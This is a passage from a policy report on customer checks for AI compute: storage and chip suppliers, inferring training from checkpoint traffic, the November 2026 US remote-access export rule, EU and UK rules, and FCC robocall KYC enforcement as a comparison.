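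Other firms build drives into complete storage systems, with their own controllers and software. The largest vendor had 31.2% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), so this market is less concentrated than the market for disks. Yezhkova and Seminara (2026) report sales of $10.3 billion in the second quarter. Systems priced above $250,000 accounted for $2.7 billion of that, 91% more than a year earlier, and the two analysts attribute the growth to large AI installations. A KYC rule could cover only systems above such a price, which would exempt most small businesses.

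But such a rule would miss most of the storage, because large cloud companies often buy bare drives and build their own systems. Even if the system vendors had spent all of their $10.3 billion on solid-state drives, they would have bought only about 25% of the $40.9 billion worth sold that quarter. The rest must have gone into servers or into storage that the buyers built themselves.

When a cloud company builds its own storage, the drive maker can at least see directly who is buying. Cloud customers accounted for 89% of Western Digital's revenue in the quarter covered by StatementDog's *威騰電子 (WDC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Data centres accounted for about 81% of Seagate's sales in the quarter to 2 October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка Seagate в ЦОД-сегменте подскочила на 63 %* (2026). As with switches, though, checking such well-known buyers would add little.

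### What suppliers have learned from the shortage

The memory shortage of 2026 has given suppliers more information about their buyers. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that third-quarter flash revenue was around 400% higher than a year earlier, although makers shipped only 14% more memory. The average price had therefore more than quadrupled. Buyers who fear running short now commit much earlier. 박 (2026) reports in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* that by December most flash makers had already allocated half of their 2027 capacity through long-term contracts.

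Disk makers have similar contracts. StatementDog's summary lists purchase agreements between Western Digital and its seven largest customers through the end of 2026, with three of the agreements running into 2027 or 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *WD points to HAMR ramp and long-term contracts as pricing power builds*, reports that multiyear contracts were still central to Western Digital's plans in August. Blocks and Files' *Seagate profits surge as cloud giants snap up HAMR drives* reports that Seagate had also committed most of its production through 2026 and was building drives to order. These companies can now see a year or more ahead how much storage their biggest customers expect to need.

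The memory makers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have also started asking buyers to disclose who the final customers are and how much they have ordered, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* reports that each company is making its own checks. The three companies also lead the market for data-centre flash drives.

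This weakens the objection that resale makes KYC impossible for component suppliers. Three of the largest suppliers have begun to check their distributors' customers, for commercial reasons and without a law requiring it. But the checks are meant to catch hoarders, so an AI developer buying through a distributor would pass as long as its demand was real. The supplier also has no duty to tell a government about the order.

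The questions also miss memory already in circulation. For example, Nikkei Asia found manufacturers buying old stock and salvaging chips from it. Customers answer these questions because they need the memory, and they may refuse once supply recovers. A government that wanted to build on the practice would therefore be wise to make answering a legal duty while the shortage lasts.

### What storage traffic shows during training

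Sales records can at best show who bought storage, so evidence of training has to come from the traffic between the storage and the servers. This traffic includes datasets and model weights. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, are probably the easiest to recognise because they are large and the cluster writes them repeatedly.

A rough calculation shows how large. Take a model with a trillion parameters, as developers call the weights and other numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint usually has to hold more than the weights, because the training software also tracks how each one has been changing. A common arrangement needs 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 each for two running averages. If the storage system can write 2 terabytes a second, then:

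- Size of the checkpoint: 1 trillion parameters × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes
- Time to write it: 14 terabytes ÷ 2 terabytes a second = 7 seconds

Both the 14 bytes and the write speed are assumptions, and real clusters vary. Some training software copies checkpoints to storage gradually in the background, so each burst lasts longer and has a lower data rate.

If this cluster wrote checkpoints every 133 minutes, the interval Lablup measured, it would spend less than 0.1% of its time writing them. An observer who took an instantaneous reading once a minute would catch about one burst in nine. A counter of total bytes written would record every burst, however rarely someone read it, so even quite simple equipment could pick up the pattern.

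The size of the burst also gives some idea of the size of the model. If the observer knows that the operator saves 14 bytes per parameter, a 14-terabyte burst implies a trillion parameters. But an operator who saved only the weights, at 2 bytes each, would write the same 14 terabytes for a model seven times as large. An observer who doesn't know the format can therefore only estimate a range.

Dataset reads are much harder to see when a model trains on text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each training step used 10 million tokens of 4 bytes each, the whole cluster would need only 40 megabytes of new data per step. The checkpoint in the example is 350,000 times larger. Training on images and video would produce more visible reads because they take up far more space. A cluster that copies its data at the start of a session, as Solar Open's did,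 hardly reads from storage after that.

A company that stores checkpoints as a service, as Amazon did for the developers of K2-Horizon, may be better placed than a drive maker to notice them. Amazon presumably received very large files of similar size, one after another, and could have noticed this from its ordinary billing records without opening the files.

### Telling training from inference

Basic inference has simpler storage needs. The servers load the weights once and then answer users from memory. For the same trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter, they would read 2 terabytes, which would take one second at the assumed speed if the storage reads as fast as it writes. They read the weights again when the operator restarts servers, adds more or installs a new model version. None of this requires writing the model back to storage, so repeated large writes suggest training.

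Newer inference systems use storage much more heavily, which makes them harder to distinguish from training. While a model works through a conversation, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache, which can be saved so that servers don't have to repeat the calculations later. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports a surge in demand for storage that can hold these caches, and expects servers to take more than half of all flash memory by the end of 2026. 박 also describes AI agents saving earlier results and looking up information in outside databases. A busy inference cluster may therefore read and write all day. Its traffic would probably follow the number of users, whereas checkpoints follow the training schedule, but an observer would need a fairly long record to tell the two apart.

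Other work also produces large, regular writes. Companies back up databases every night, and scientists running long simulations save checkpoints for the same reason AI developers do. Bursts alone are also weak evidence, since nacicankaya's study of network taps cites figures showing that the storage system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second and averages about 3.

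Lablup came closest to testing detection when it counted checkpoints from write traffic, but it already knew that the cluster was training a model. Working out what an unknown cluster is doing is harder. The work by nacicankaya estimates the practicality and cost of tapping storage links, but does not measure how reliably the taps would identify training. Neither work provides an error rate. A proper test would collect traffic from clusters doing training, inference, simulations and backups, and report how often an observer mistook one for another.

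Encryption hides which dataset the servers read and what a checkpoint contains, though in most cases an observer could still measure how much data moved and when. According to nacicankaya, Nvidia plans to encrypt more of the traffic inside its systems, including traffic to storage, while several rival chip makers leave the links between their chips unencrypted. An operator that holds the keys could give them to a verifier later, but some secure hardware keeps the keys even from the operator, and then nobody could decrypt the recorded traffic.

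Disk makers see none of this traffic unless the operator sends back telemetry, and they could hardly detect a training run from their sales records, because a run needs so little storage by the disk industry's standards. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model kept 523 checkpoints, as many as Lablup counted, they would take up about 7.3 petabytes. That would fill roughly 370 of Western Digital's data-centre drives, at their average capacity in the third quarter of 2024. The company sold about 7 million of those drives that quarter.

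## Customer checks and reporting rules for rented computing

When a developer rents computing power, the cloud company or data-centre operator orders the disks, switches and chips in its own name, and usually only that company knows which developer is using them. The US government has been trying since 2021 to make these companies identify their foreign customers. It started with an order aimed at hackers, and in November 2026 it issued an export rule that depends on who rents AI chips abroad.

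### Why renting escaped export controls

US export controls cover items that leave the country, move from one foreign country to another, or change user or use within a foreign country. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud did not fall under its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also held that a company could let foreigners use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

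The opinion became far more important after the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, because Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to import. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that gained access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud services and other third parties. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cloud access is now a "path of least resistance" for restricted organisations.

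### The unfinished rule on foreign cloud customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. The order required the Commerce Department to make American providers of "infrastructure as a service" verify the identity of foreign customers. The term means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. These providers can include companies that rent out storage, but not the firms that sell them the drives.

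The department took three years to publish a full proposal. The January 2024 version would have required each provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. Providers would also have had to certify their procedures to the department every year and make their foreign resellers run the same checks.

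President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had also called for providers to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal therefore combined a KYC rule with some usage reporting.

The department never finished the rule under Biden. In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) said the department might still update the proposal by the end of the year. Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place.

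### Reports on large clusters

The 2023 order also set up the reporting scheme for large clusters mentioned earlier, with a computing threshold of 10^20 operations a second and a network threshold of 100 gigabits a second. The owner of such a cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power. Companies also had to report plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly and raising the network threshold to more than 300 gigabits a second. The 504-chip cluster that trained Solar Open, with its 400-gigabit ports, would have exceeded either network threshold but fallen far below the computing threshold, which is equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if they calculate with 8-bit numbers, or 100,000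 with 16-bit numbers.

A switch vendor's order records could have helped to show whether a cluster met the speed test, but the test would have excluded few large clusters, because an operator with 50,000 H100s would almost certainly connect them with fast links anyway. The scheme ended with the executive order, before the bureau had finalised its proposal.

### A rule about chips that works like a rule about customers

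By 2026 Congress was trying to bring rented computing directly under export law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expected that cloud companies would need to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions to comply. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

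Some KYC duties arrived sooner, as conditions on chip sales that exporters pass down the supply chain by contract. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider exports of certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the exporter must require the final recipient of the chips to screen its own customers, so that unauthorised parties cannot use them remotely.

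The bureau issued a more general rule in November without waiting for the bill, and the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

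The rule still does not treat renting as an export, but an exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data centre can be anywhere abroad.

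The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose an operator in Thailand imports chips to serve local banks and two years later starts renting them to a Chinese AI developer. The bureau counts this change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips haven't moved, and the operator needs a licence for it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale.

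**Covered items.** The rule covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Their export classifications are 3A090 and 4A090, plus certain products in other categories, marked ".z", that meet the same performance limits. The rule excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A foreign company's server is not exempt just because American parts make up only a small share of it.

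Under US export law, a company "knows" something if it has reason to know it or is aware of a high probability that it is true. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. Morgan Lewis cites a July 2025 settlement, with a $140 million penalty, as the first to rest on this wider meaning. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published warning signs for chip sellers. One is a cloud company that cannot or will not confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. A signed statement from the customer may not be enough to settle that doubt.

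A licence is needed only above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. The limit applies to the total at one data centre or across several "linked data centers", which are sites with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But companies also train recommenders on large numbers of AI chips, so the operator has to find out what a customer is running. Orders for chips or switches do not show this.

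**Existing services.** A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to the listed companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The same rule requires licences for exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The reports will give the bureau a record of some sales it would otherwise have missed, but they again cover only chips. Other provisions tighten checks on chip factories and formally cancel the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

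### How many chips reach the threshold

TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

- TPP of one H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- Chips needed to pass the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758

The usual H100 server holds eight chips, so 95 servers are enough. Fewer of the newer chips are needed:

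| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

The cluster that trained Solar Open had 504 B200 chips, or about 18 million TPP, which is about 50% over the limit. An operator would therefore need a licence to rent out the same cluster in Malaysia to a Chinese developer. The limit is very low for frontier developers. A cluster at the limit, with 758 H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The 2023 reporting scheme's threshold for clusters was about 67 times as high.

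The threshold measures the computing power available to customers, not how long they use it. It also seems to combine all customers from listed countries at one site. If three Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s from the same data centre, they would have about 14.2 million TPP between them and the operator would need a licence. A single company that rented 300 from each of three unconnected operators would have the same computing power, but none of the operators would exceed the limit or be able to see the total. An authority could add up such rentals only if operators reported rentals below the threshold, which the November rule does not require.

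### What the rule means for other suppliers

The new control does not cover switches, optical transceivers or storage systems unless they contain a controlled chip. Many switches belong to 5A002 and 5A992, the export categories for products with encryption, but the rule covers only the ".z" items in those categories, which, unlike ordinary Ethernet switches, have the computing performance of a controlled AI chip. The rule covers a complete Nvidia rack, including the NVLink switches inside it, because of the AI chips it contains. Other export restrictions, such as those on companies on the Entity List, still apply to network and storage equipment.

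The rule assigns data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories a duty to investigate their customers, including any owners in China or the other listed countries. It assigns no such duty to a company that sells only switches or disks to a data centre.

An older provision, General Prohibition 10, could affect some suppliers. It forbids companies to sell, finance, store, use or service an item if they know someone has broken export law in connection with it. A contractor who repairs AI servers in a data centre could break this rule if they knew the operator lacked a required licence for the chips. A switch vendor that repairs only its own switches is probably safer, since the violation concerns the chips. But large clusters often need vendors to work together, as in the Lablup case, and an engineer who tunes the whole network may find it harder to claim they were not servicing the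 chips.

Suppliers of power and cooling could also provide evidence. Another of the May 2025 warning signs is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or floor space for the chips it has ordered. Such a site may be a front for chips that are going elsewhere. The operator could sign a statement saying it has the capacity, but an invoice for transformers or a contract for cooling equipment would be harder to fake, especially if the chip seller could confirm it with the supplier. This check would need no telemetry and very little new law.

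Suppliers would be less help in finding sites just above the new threshold. The bureau's guidance recommends extra scrutiny of data centres with 10 megawatts or more for AI servers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10 megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, and at that ratio 758 H100s would need only about 0.8 megawatts. Based on the planning figures for Meta's much larger cluster, they would need about 60 back-end switches, and a vendor could easily mistake an order that size for one from an ordinary business.

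These suppliers also cannot see how an operator divides its chips among customers. An operator with 5,000 H100s might tell the bureau that Chinese companies use only 700 of them. Network orders could confirm the total, and a power meter could show that the machines were busy. To check the figure of 700, the bureau would need the operator's billing records and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips.

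### Who knows which sites are linked

The rule's definition of linked data centres may make another group of suppliers important. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies in Singapore and another 400 across the border in Malaysia. Each site has about 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit. If the sites are linked, their combined total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

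Some operators lease the fibre between their sites from firms such as Lumen and Zayo. Others rent a ready-made connection from a telecoms company, or buy equipment from firms such as Ciena and Nokia to send data over their own fibre. A contract for a leased line normally gives the two addresses, the capacity and the start date. The supplier therefore holds good evidence, independent of the operator, that the two sites have a connection.

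Their records are much less useful for showing whether the sites work as one. Most companies with several data centres connect them, if only for backups. The capacity of the link is not conclusive either, because even a modest connection lets an operator copy a very large model between sites. The 14-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example would take under five minutes to cross a 400-gigabit link and about three hours to cross a 10-gigabit one. Very fast links between sites would be more suspicious, because operators need them to split a single training job in the usual way.

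Better evidence comes from the scheduling software that moves jobs between sites and from the storage systems that copy the data. Some storage vendors sell copying as a feature and may learn from support telemetry which systems a customer has paired. The scheduling software's vendor could know more, but an operator can run its own scheduler and keep the logs private.

The bureau could use the link suppliers' records to choose which operators to question. It could, for instance, ask a licence applicant to list the connections between its sites, then compare the list with the suppliers' contracts. This would work best with American suppliers, which the bureau can order to produce records. A telecoms company in Singapore or Malaysia might need its government's permission to share them. The largest cloud companies also own much of their fibre, so some links may have no outside supplier.

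### European and British rules

American proposals would mostly make cloud companies investigate their customers, whereas the main European Union law on cloud companies makes them keep records of their suppliers. That law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, is a cybersecurity law that also covers data-centre operators, and it requires both to manage the risks posed by their direct suppliers. A detailed regulation of October 2024 also requires them to keep a register of those suppliers and of the products and services each one provides. National authorities can ask for documents when they supervise a company.

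These registers list some of the equipment that interests an AI regulator, including switches and storage systems. But the EU created them to deal with hacking and outages, so they don't have to record which purchases were for AI clusters. An authority that wanted to use them to find large training runs would probably need a new legal purpose. It could then require operators to add quantities and sites to their existing registers, which would be cheaper than starting a new system of supplier reports.

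NIS2 requires companies that register internet domain names to collect and verify details of the people registering them. The directive places no equivalent duty on cloud companies to identify customers who rent AI chips.

The EU's AI Act places its duties mainly on the developers and users of AI systems. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, and must keep records of the computing power and energy used. The Act doesn't require cloud companies to confirm the developer's figure. If the developer rents its chips, the Commission could check the figure with the cloud company, which has billing records.

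British cybersecurity rules have covered cloud companies since 2018. In November 2025, the UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend them to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. By the rough ratio used earlier, one megawatt is enough for about 1,000 H100s, so the one-megawatt limit is close to the American limit for rented chips.

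The bill also proposed letting regulators designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. Unlike the American rule, this could in principle cover a firm that sells network or power equipment to data centres. But a designated supplier would have to protect its own systems and report cyber incidents, not check who was training a model. A maker of specialised AI switches might also not qualify for designation, since its customers could keep running their existing clusters for months without it.

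### Objections and doubts about enforcement

Data-centre operators object that they are being asked to do a government's work. Morgan Lewis argues that data centres are not the police, "nor are they even financial institutions". Banks have had decades to build up their customer checks, and an operator tracing a company's ultimate parent through several countries will sometimes get it wrong. But the law requires an operator to investigate warning signs, not to be certain. Operators also choose their largest customers carefully for commercial reasons. A customer renting 758 H100s at an illustrative price of $2 an hour each would owe more than $13 million a year, and few operators would do that much business with a company they could not identify.

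Morgan Lewis warns that some Chinese customers may be legally unable to sign a contract accepting that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests that each side could instead promise to provide the information the other needs to obey its own laws, without endorsing either country's rules. This would help a willing customer unless its government had forbidden it to hand over the information.

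American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that restrictions on remote access would probably also hold back AI development in the United States. American cloud companies could lose foreign customers, which would leave them less money for new data centres. The November rule limits these losses by exempting recommenders and smaller rentals. The separate licence requirement for the five countries is broader, because it depends on where the chips are going. For example, a Brazilian company with no Chinese customers may need a licence that its American competitor in Brazil does not.

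Lawyers have also questioned how the bureau made the rule. Morrison Foerster considers some of its claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, and operators who relied on the 2009 opinion had good reason to think they were acting lawfully. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bureau imposed the changes without the usual notice and comment. The faster procedure gave Chinese companies less time to stock up on computing power, but it also left operators to work out what "linked" meant after the 90 days had begun.

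In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step in closing loopholes. The rule leaves at least one open, because it covers chips that someone exports or transfers abroad and does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips that have never left the United States. The cloud proposal of January 2024 would at least have required American providers to identify such customers. The Institute for Security and Technology describes access to computers in the United States as a target of the Remote Access Security Act.

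Enforcement is even harder abroad. CSIS doubted that the United States could enforce its chip controls in the long term when Chinese companies could work through intermediaries. Johnson reports that US policymakers are now scrutinising Megaspeed, a company that made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If officials cannot be sure where a chip is, they will find it even harder to learn who is using one over the internet. A customer can also change how it uses rented chips in an afternoon, without the trucks and export papers needed to move thousands of them.

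The bureau relies mainly on foreign operators' future need for more American chips. An operator caught serving Chinese companies without a licence could lose access to the next generation, much as Seagate faces a possible export ban if it breaks its settlement. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales. These threats should matter most to large operators that plan to expand, and less to a small one that already has its chips and expects to close in three years.

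Operators could also switch to Chinese chips. The bureau tried to discourage this in May 2025 by warning that companies in any country might break US law by using certain advanced Chinese chips, because their makers had probably needed an American licence to design or produce them. An operator that gave up Nvidia chips to serve Chinese customers could therefore break a different US rule. To detect this, the bureau would have to learn which chips the operator was using after it had stopped buying from American chip makers, though the operator might still buy switches from Arista or disks from Seagate.

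## Know-your-customer rules for telephone companies

The US government never finished its rule on foreign cloud customers, but telephone companies in the United States already must know their customers. This duty exists because scammers use robocalls, which are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, to reach thousands of people cheaply. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, relies on telephone companies to keep these calls off their networks. It can fine a company that does too little and order all the others to stop accepting that company's calls.

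### Who has to check whom

The know-your-customer rule applies to the "originating provider", the company that first puts a customer's call onto the telephone network. This company must take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who they are. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) explains that the commission has never prescribed particular checks. In 2020 the commission told companies they could comply "in a number of ways", as long as their measures actually restricted illegal calls.

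EPIC's *FCC to Prohibit Call Traffic from Providers* (2022) notes that a call often crosses several networks before reaching the recipient. A second rule therefore covers dealings between telephone companies. Each company must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies passing calls directly to it are not using its network to carry a high volume of illegal traffic.

The FCC also runs the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register it opened in 2021. Every company that carries calls must file its business details there, along with a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network. The register holds more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). A telephone company may accept calls directly from another company only if that company is in the register, though it must always let calls to 911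 through.

A case from New Hampshire shows how these duties fit together. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who was not involved. The FCC found that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a company called Voice Broadcasting. Voice Broadcasting used another company, Life Corp., which sent the calls through the telephone company Lingo Telecom. From there they travelled to the voters' own telephone companies.

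As the originating provider, Lingo had to know its customer, but its direct customer was Life Corp., and Kramer was two steps further back. Lingo also had to sign each call digitally under the STIR/SHAKEN system, so that companies handling the call later could judge how far to trust the caller ID. It gave the calls the highest grade, which CyberScoop explains means that the signer has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. Lingo had not independently checked whether Life Corp.'s customers had the right to use the number, according to Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*.

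The next company on the route had to confirm that Lingo was in the database and take steps to ensure that Lingo was not sending it large amounts of illegal traffic. Any later company had to make the same checks on the one before it. None of them had to find out about Kramer, and Lingo's signatures gave them little reason to look further.

Investigators can trace a suspicious call back along its route by asking each company where the call came from. Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* that companies must answer these "traceback" requests within 24 hours.

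### Lingo and Telnyx

In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo. It blamed poor customer checks but formally charged Lingo with signing the calls incorrectly. Lingo settled in August for $1 million and a compliance plan, the first of its kind, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* (2024). The payment came to about $250 for each of the 3,978 calls Lingo reported carrying, out of roughly 9,581 in all.

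Lingo agreed to collect much more information from its customers, including proof of their legal name and address, recent evidence that the business was in good standing, and signs of a commercial presence such as a website. These checks would make it harder to open an account under a false name. They might not have stopped the New Hampshire calls, where the missing check was whether the person behind them had any right to the number. Life Corp. was a real marketing firm and could probably have produced every document.

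In February 2025, the FCC proposed its first penalty under the KYC rule itself, against the internet telephone company Telnyx, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025). Telnyx customers had posed as a nonexistent FCC "Fraud Prevention Team", and some of the people they called worked for the FCC, as Devine, Bagg and Smith point out in *HWG LLP Client Advisory*. The scammers made about 1,800 calls on their first day before Telnyx noticed and shut them off, according to Roth Jackson's *Vague Rules Strictly Enforced*. The proposed penalty of nearly $4.5 million works out at $2,500 a call.

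Telnyx asked the customers for their names and their email, physical and internet addresses but did not verify them, and the names and physical addresses were fake. The customers also paid in Bitcoin. The FCC said this further helped them hide their identities but did not base its findings on it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025).

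Telnyx (2025) denied the allegations and said the FCC's regulations had never required perfection. In its formal reply, *Notice of Apparent Liability*, it argued that the FCC had turned a duty to take effective measures into strict liability for any customer who got past a provider's checks. One commissioner dissented, citing the Supreme Court's Jarkesy decision, which limits the fines that agencies can impose without a jury trial.

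Telnyx seems to be right that the standard was unclear, since the FCC itself wrote in April 2026 that it wanted to reduce "regulatory uncertainty" about customer checks. But an unverified name and address do little to identify a customer. In this case the company's monitoring of calls worked better than its checks at sign-up, though only after the scammers had reached many people.

### Cutting a company off

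When the FCC removes a company from the database, other telephone companies must stop accepting its calls within two business days. Removal can stop a company that cannot pay a fine. The FCC also acts against companies that ignore the database. In April 2026, it proposed a penalty against Voxbeam Telecommunications for carrying calls from a foreign company that was not listed there.

In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 companies, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback, and on 25 August it removed another 1,203. These removals account for nearly all of the more than 1,400 Keith reports since January 2025.

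The FCC's removals in 2026 were smaller and more often a response to companies refusing to cooperate. In March it removed Belthrough, which had ignored a notice about suspected illegal calls. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), the company cannot file again without the FCC's consent. On 13 November the FCC removed eight companies that had failed to answer repeated traceback requests.

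For serious violations, the FCC can remove a company after giving it ten days to respond, so the whole process could take about two weeks. Seagate, by comparison, sold drives to Huawei for 13 months. But the FCC often takes longer than two weeks. The FCC (2026) cut off 14 companies on 2 September, more than five months after a March order told them and 21 others to correct their filings. It had already removed all 35 once and let them back in provisionally.

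Refusal to connect is a strong sanction because a telephone company needs others to carry its calls every day and has almost nothing to sell without them. A data centre that has already bought its switches and drives can keep training models without their makers, which it needs mainly for spare parts, support and its next expansion. A vendor's refusal would therefore do most harm to an operator that was still building. Electricity, leased fibre and rented chips are closer to a telephone connection, since an operator needs them continuously. A telephone company must be in the FCC's database before anyone may accept its calls, so a newly invented company starts out excluded. The Entity List works the opposite way, by naming buyers for suppliers to refuse. A register of approved data centres, similar to the FCC's database, would spare equipment vendors having to recognise every suspicious buyer,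 but its value would depend on how well applicants were checked.

### Empty filings and new names

Joining the FCC's database has been too easy. The FCC removed the 1,388 companies in August 2025 because their filings lacked required information. In 2024 it removed 12 companies that had uploaded unrelated documents in place of their plans, and another that had submitted a tax document. Until they were removed, other telephone companies could lawfully accept their calls. Some businesses that are only telephone customers have also filed, sometimes because their telephone company insisted. As a result, the database does not give a reliable count of the companies it is meant to cover.

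A removed company's owners can try to return under another name. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The three shared staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC also suspects that some people file for companies that do not yet operate, so that a removed company can quickly resume business under one of those names.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed letting its staff hold back suspicious filings before they appear in the database. It also asked whether new companies should have to provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company does not. The bank would have its own reasons to investigate the company, and owners would have to pay each time they registered a company under a new name. Honest small companies would have to pay too, so the FCC is considering an exemption for those that have operated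 for three years. Other options include independent audits and bans on the people behind companies removed from the database.

The FCC adopted related rules on 19 November 2026. Internet calling companies will need new national-security certifications to obtain US telephone numbers directly, even if they already have this access, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to US numbers.

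### From a general duty to a checklist

The FCC's April 2026 proposal would make the KYC rule much less vague by adding specific checks. The FCC asks whether telephone companies should have to collect every customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second telephone number. Customers who make large numbers of calls would also have to say what the service is for and give the internet address behind each call. The telephone company would check these details against official records and keep the details for four years after the customer left. It would look more closely at customers who use virtual offices, have newly created websites or pay in cryptocurrency.

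Each illegal call could bring a penalty of $2,500, the same rate as in the Telnyx case. At that rate, a single careless sign-up could cost a company millions, since even the 3,978 calls Lingo carried would come to almost $10 million. Some industry groups want a "safe harbour" that would protect a company from penalties if it had made the expected checks. This would address Telnyx's complaint about strict liability, but it would also give companies less reason to investigate suspicious calls from a customer whose documents were in order.

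The Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group, suggested letting telephone companies rely on checks another company had already made. The FCC declined because this could create a loophole. The Lingo case supports that decision, since each company on the route had some reason to assume that someone earlier had checked the caller.

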